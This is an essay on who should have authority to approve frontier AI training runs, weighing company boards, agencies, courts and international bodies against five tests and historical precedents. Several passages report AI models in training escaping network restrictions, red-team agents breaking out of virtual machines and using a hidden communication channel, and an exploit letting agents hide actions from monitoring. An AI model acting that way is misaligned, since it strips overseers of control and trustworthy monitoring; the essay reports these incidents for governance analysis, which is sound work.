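An authority could keep an excellent record of its forecasts and still have no right to decide for the people whom a training run endangers. Another might have that right but be unable to see the evidence or stop anybody. Five tests help to compare the bodies that might approve frontier training:

- *Power to refuse*: if the body says no, the run does not go ahead.
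- *Independence*: its members gain nothing by saying yes, and the applicant cannot choose, pay or dismiss them.
- *Access to the facts*: they can see whatever the developer knows, and they have staff who understand it.
- *Accountability*: the people exposed to the danger can find out what the body decided, object to it and help to replace its members.
- *Reach*: its decisions bind the applicant's rivals too.

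The FDA's advisers on aducanumab were independent and had seen the data, but they could not refuse approval. The AEC could refuse a permit for Fermi 1, but it was also supposed to promote nuclear power.

Some of these qualities are hard to combine. Most people who understand frontier training work for a developer or recently did, so a body with expert staff will struggle to be independent. An international body might have authority over every developer, but an ordinary voter would have almost no influence over it.

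| Body | Power to refuse | Independence | Access to the facts | Accountability to those exposed | Reach over rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Yes, for its own runs | Weak | Best of all | Almost none | None |
| Industry body | Only what its members grant | Weak, since applicants run it | Good, if members share | Almost none | Members only |
| National agency | Yes, if the law provides it | Fair, but companies may win it over | Good, with inspectors and expert staff | Indirect, and only to citizens | Developers that work or sell in the country |
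| Court | Yes, once somebody sues | Strong | Mostly what the two sides present | Weak, though judges give public reasons | Mainly the parties to the case |
| Legislature | Yes, by passing a law | Fair, despite lobbying | Poor | Strong, but only to citizens | The same as a national agency |
| International body | Only if governments grant it | Fair, unless powerful members dominate | Depends on inspection rights | Very indirect | Potentially worldwide |

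No body in the table passes every test, but a country could combine several bodies. Its legislature could decide how much danger is acceptable, an agency could judge each run against that limit, and a court could hear appeals from developers and objectors. The agency's experts would have knowledge that legislators lack, and legislators could act if the agency grew too close to the companies. But these bodies all belong to one country, so people abroad would still have no say.

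A court acting alone has a more basic problem, which is its limited reach. thezvi reports that in late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. An order against OpenAI would have left its rivals free to continue. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for the whole industry.

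### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI stopped and restarted its frontier training twice in 2026, which makes it a good test of what a company can do when it acts as its own approving authority. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards, which senior management can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

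OpenAI's safety committee has become more independent since the company created it in May 2024. Its leaders then included Sam Altman, the chief executive, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. That September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI also gave it authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run.

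On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, which it had paused after the Hugging Face break-in. It was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. Reporters heard about the restart on 1 September, the same day OpenAI, in *Path to Astra*, designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

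Twenty-three days after the restart, a model in training got past the network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped again. The escape shows that a developer's confidence in its containment may be a poor guide to whether it will hold, even right after a review. The August decision may still have been justified, since OpenAI had spent the hold gathering evidence about how its models behave, and the escape depended on a configuration error that such evidence might never have revealed.

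The September pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI had set teams of its own agents to attack the research systems, and they found ways to break out of virtual machines (software that isolates a program from the computer it runs on) and a hidden channel through which agents could communicate. The company fixed what it could and resumed, without giving the models live internet access. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which OpenAI wrote that "we resumed" and described such attacks as part of the safety cases "we use to decide" whether training can proceed.

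OpenAI itself decided to restart, but the announcement does not identify who in the company approved it. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist may well have signed off, as the company's September guidelines recommend. In November, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. That wording does not establish whether either body examined the restart beforehand.

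Of the five tests, OpenAI did best on access to the facts. Its leaders could see the logs, the code and the results of the attacks, but they did not know everything. METR and another outside safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

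OpenAI partly met the test of power to refuse. Its leaders stopped the training even though this hurt the company, which is more than many critics expected of them. But the Safety Advisory Group could only advise the leaders to stop it.

The process failed the other three tests. The managers who could approve the restart worked for the company that wanted it. The board committee is further removed, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large financial stake in the company, so a refusal that hurt the company would also cost the foundation money. The process also lacked accountability, because the public learned of the October restart 22 days late and could not have objected beforehand. OpenAI has not said what improvements would justify giving models broader internet access again, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model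 training*. Its decisions also did not apply to other developers.

### Why developers want shared rules

Other AI developers also set their own limits, as OpenAI does. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies nine developers whose policies contained capability thresholds in 2025, and each company had written its own policy. Companies can also change the rules they write. In August, with its largest run still on hold, OpenAI said it planned to update its Preparedness Framework, Help Net Security reports. That framework may also define catastrophic risk differently from the document OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law, according to the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

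On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for shared standards instead. They want safeguards at each capability threshold and limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

Their main reason is that a developer that stops alone falls behind its rivals. OpenAI says the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that the company was making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. If the leading developers are about three months apart, an 11-day pause reduces the leader's advantage by roughly an eighth. Several pauses a year could eliminate it, unless rivals had to pause too.

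This is a good argument for common rules, but it does not show that the companies should write or enforce them. A law would protect a cautious developer at least as well. The argument also does not excuse a company from stopping alone when its own run is unsafe. Stanciuc (2026) recalls in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Altman himself has said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do.

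In their proposal, Altman and Brockman name no threshold and nobody to enforce one, though an authority would need these most. Jakub Pachocki's essay eight days earlier also omitted both. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's published perplexity scores dropped from roughly 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to less than 0.8 with the latest models, but Pachocki did not say at what score the first limit should apply. Because perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, a limit based mainly on it would be easier on a developer that gets more of its progress from reinforcement learning.

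Pachocki also wants laboratories to agree on ways to check each other's safety claims. Rivals have the expertise and would be motivated to find a competitor's mistakes. But each reviewer would soon need approval for its own work, and might go easy on a rival in the hope of similar treatment. The reviews would also give laboratories access to one another's most valuable secrets.

Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In a post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. One of those details is how society would decide. If no public body has the power to refuse approval, the companies will in practice decide for it.

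### A standards body and an accord

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety organisation by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. It would cover three of the most important developers, but not Meta, xAI or any Chinese company unless they joined. Its power to refuse approval would depend on what its members agreed to, and a member that disliked a decision might leave.

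The nuclear industry offers the best precedent for such a body. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspect plants and report frankly to the plants' owners. Many observers credit it with improving safety. But it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the problems fixed. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found operators there asleep on duty and shut the plant down, and peer pressure worked better after the regulator had shown that it would act.

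Industry bodies can also serve their strongest members. In the United States, a private association writes a model electrical code that many governments adopt. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, packed the association's annual meeting with new members to vote against allowing plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that antitrust law could apply to their conduct.

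Antitrust law could also hinder a sincere safety agreement. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Competitors may still write safety standards together, but a promise among three companies to delay their best products would be legally riskier. thezvi points out that a company avoids this problem if it slows down in response to a law or a lawsuit. This gives even a willing industry a practical reason to want a public authority.

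On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name somebody to oversee it, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI already had a board committee when its agents got out in July. The accord's reach is wider than the planned standards body's, but it has no legal force, so it does not give anyone the power to refuse approval.

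### Evaluators and regulators

An authority that relies on outside evaluators also has to consider who pays them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories went on to pollute less.

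An AI regulator could copy most of this. It could charge developers a levy, assign the evaluators itself and make developers keep a copy of each tested model so that someone else could repeat the tests. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Evaluators that refuse payment can still depend on developers for access. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to examine unreleased models, which they can withdraw.

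Public regulators can lose their independence too, which economists call *regulatory capture*. This can happen without bribery, when officials depend on the industry for information, hope to work in it later, or come to see its problems as their own. The Federal Aviation Administration, the model for Anthropic's June proposal, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software involved. Congress responded by requiring the agency to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf.

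The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to limit how much an agency delegates, to publish its reasons and to let objectors challenge a permit in court. Leaving the decision with the company would not avoid the problem, because the company's own interests influence its decision from the start.

An agency that cannot keep up with the technology will do damage under either a licence or a stop power, but a licence gives the most influential companies a reason to help get it properly staffed, because a slow agency holds up their training. Under a stop power, a slow agency lets everything through, which benefits any developer that wants to avoid scrutiny. A licence also gives companies a reason to press for quick approvals, so the levy should not depend on how many approvals the agency grants.

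### People who cannot vote

Dutch people living near the breeder reactor at Kalkar could not vote for the German parliament whose law allowed it, though their own government helped pay for it. Frontier AI training puts nearly everyone in the world in a similar position, exposed to the risk but unable to vote for the legislators who could allow it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that if everyone whom a decision might affect should have a vote on it, practically everybody should have a vote on practically everything. He treats this as an argument for something like world government or, failing that, for duties to compensate outsiders, but compensation would be of little use if AI caused human extinction.

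A more modest answer is to give foreigners a hearing. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a government that plans a project likely to cause significant environmental harm across a border must notify the affected countries, let their citizens comment, and take the comments into account. The treaty gives them no veto, and governments can easily neglect it. In 2016, its compliance committee found that Britain had not properly notified its neighbours about the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant, which Britain had approved three years earlier.

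An AI authority could publish a summary of each safety case, accept objections from people in any country and answer the serious ones. It could also count a foreign death as heavily as a domestic one when it sets the acceptable risk. These measures would make its decisions fairer, but foreigners still could not remove the officials who make those decisions.

The remaining candidate is an international body. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. They still suggested an international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee the most capable systems. Such a body would have the widest reach of any in the table, but governments would have to give it the power to refuse approval. MIRI's draft treaty would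 initially put two governments in charge, so people elsewhere would have inspectors to protect them but hardly any say over the rules.

Future people cannot be consulted, but someone can represent them. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016. Israel's parliament had one from 2001 to 2006 and then let the post lapse, which shows that such an office lasts only while living politicians want it. A commissioner could press for a stricter limit on irreversible risks, since later generations can correct almost any other mistake. The commissioner would also have to consider what those generations would lose if a useful technology came much later or never.

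### When a refusal moves the work abroad

A refusal may do harm if another country allows the same run with worse safeguards. Suppose a run has a 1 per cent chance of disaster at home and 3 per cent abroad. If the authority refuses and there is a 40 per cent chance that someone carries out the run abroad, the risk is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 per cent, slightly higher than the 1 per cent risk of approving it. Refusal would reduce the risk only if the chance of relocation were below one in three.

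The authority can make it less likely that a developer it refuses will train the model elsewhere. Governments can control exports of advanced chips, and a jurisdiction with a large market, such as the EU, can ban models that developers trained elsewhere to avoid its rules. An authority that always gave in to the threat of relocation would have no real power to refuse. If every country gave in because it expected the others to, they would all approve training runs that none of them wanted.

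Research that moves abroad because of a restriction may also end up somewhere safer. In 1978, American rules required the strictest containment for experiments with the human insulin gene, so Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard took its work to Porton Down, a British government site with a suitable laboratory. The restriction ensured that the team used better containment without stopping the research. This worked because Britain also took the danger seriously, which is an argument for countries to agree on minimum standards even if they cannot agree on a common authority.

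### What the public wants

Americans have told pollsters fairly clearly that they do not want the companies to decide alone. In spring 2025, Gallup asked just over 3,000 adults to choose between two policies. Eighty per cent thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. About seven in ten wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests.

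That autumn, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Five per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns against developing superhuman AI before it is proven safe and controllable, so its wording deserves more suspicion than Gallup's.

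Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and neither included a question about who should approve a particular training run. The answers are consistent with support for a public agency that uses independent evaluators, but also with support for a ban. Most respondents had presumably never seen a safety case, and polls measure what people think before they have heard the arguments.

In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents whether disputed genetic research should go ahead. Harvard planned a laboratory for moving genes between organisms, and some scientists feared that it might create new diseases. The city council imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments and appointed the board, which included no specialists in the field. The members spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they recommended letting the research go ahead with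 more safeguards than the federal government required, and the council made their conditions law.

The board did well on independence and accountability, and it took the time to learn the facts. It was also backed by a council that could refuse approval. Its authority ended at the city limits. The strict rules did not drive the industry away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. A national panel could question developers and evaluators in the same way before a legislature set the acceptable risk for frontier training. Its members would need access to confidential test results, and they could not spend months on every training run.
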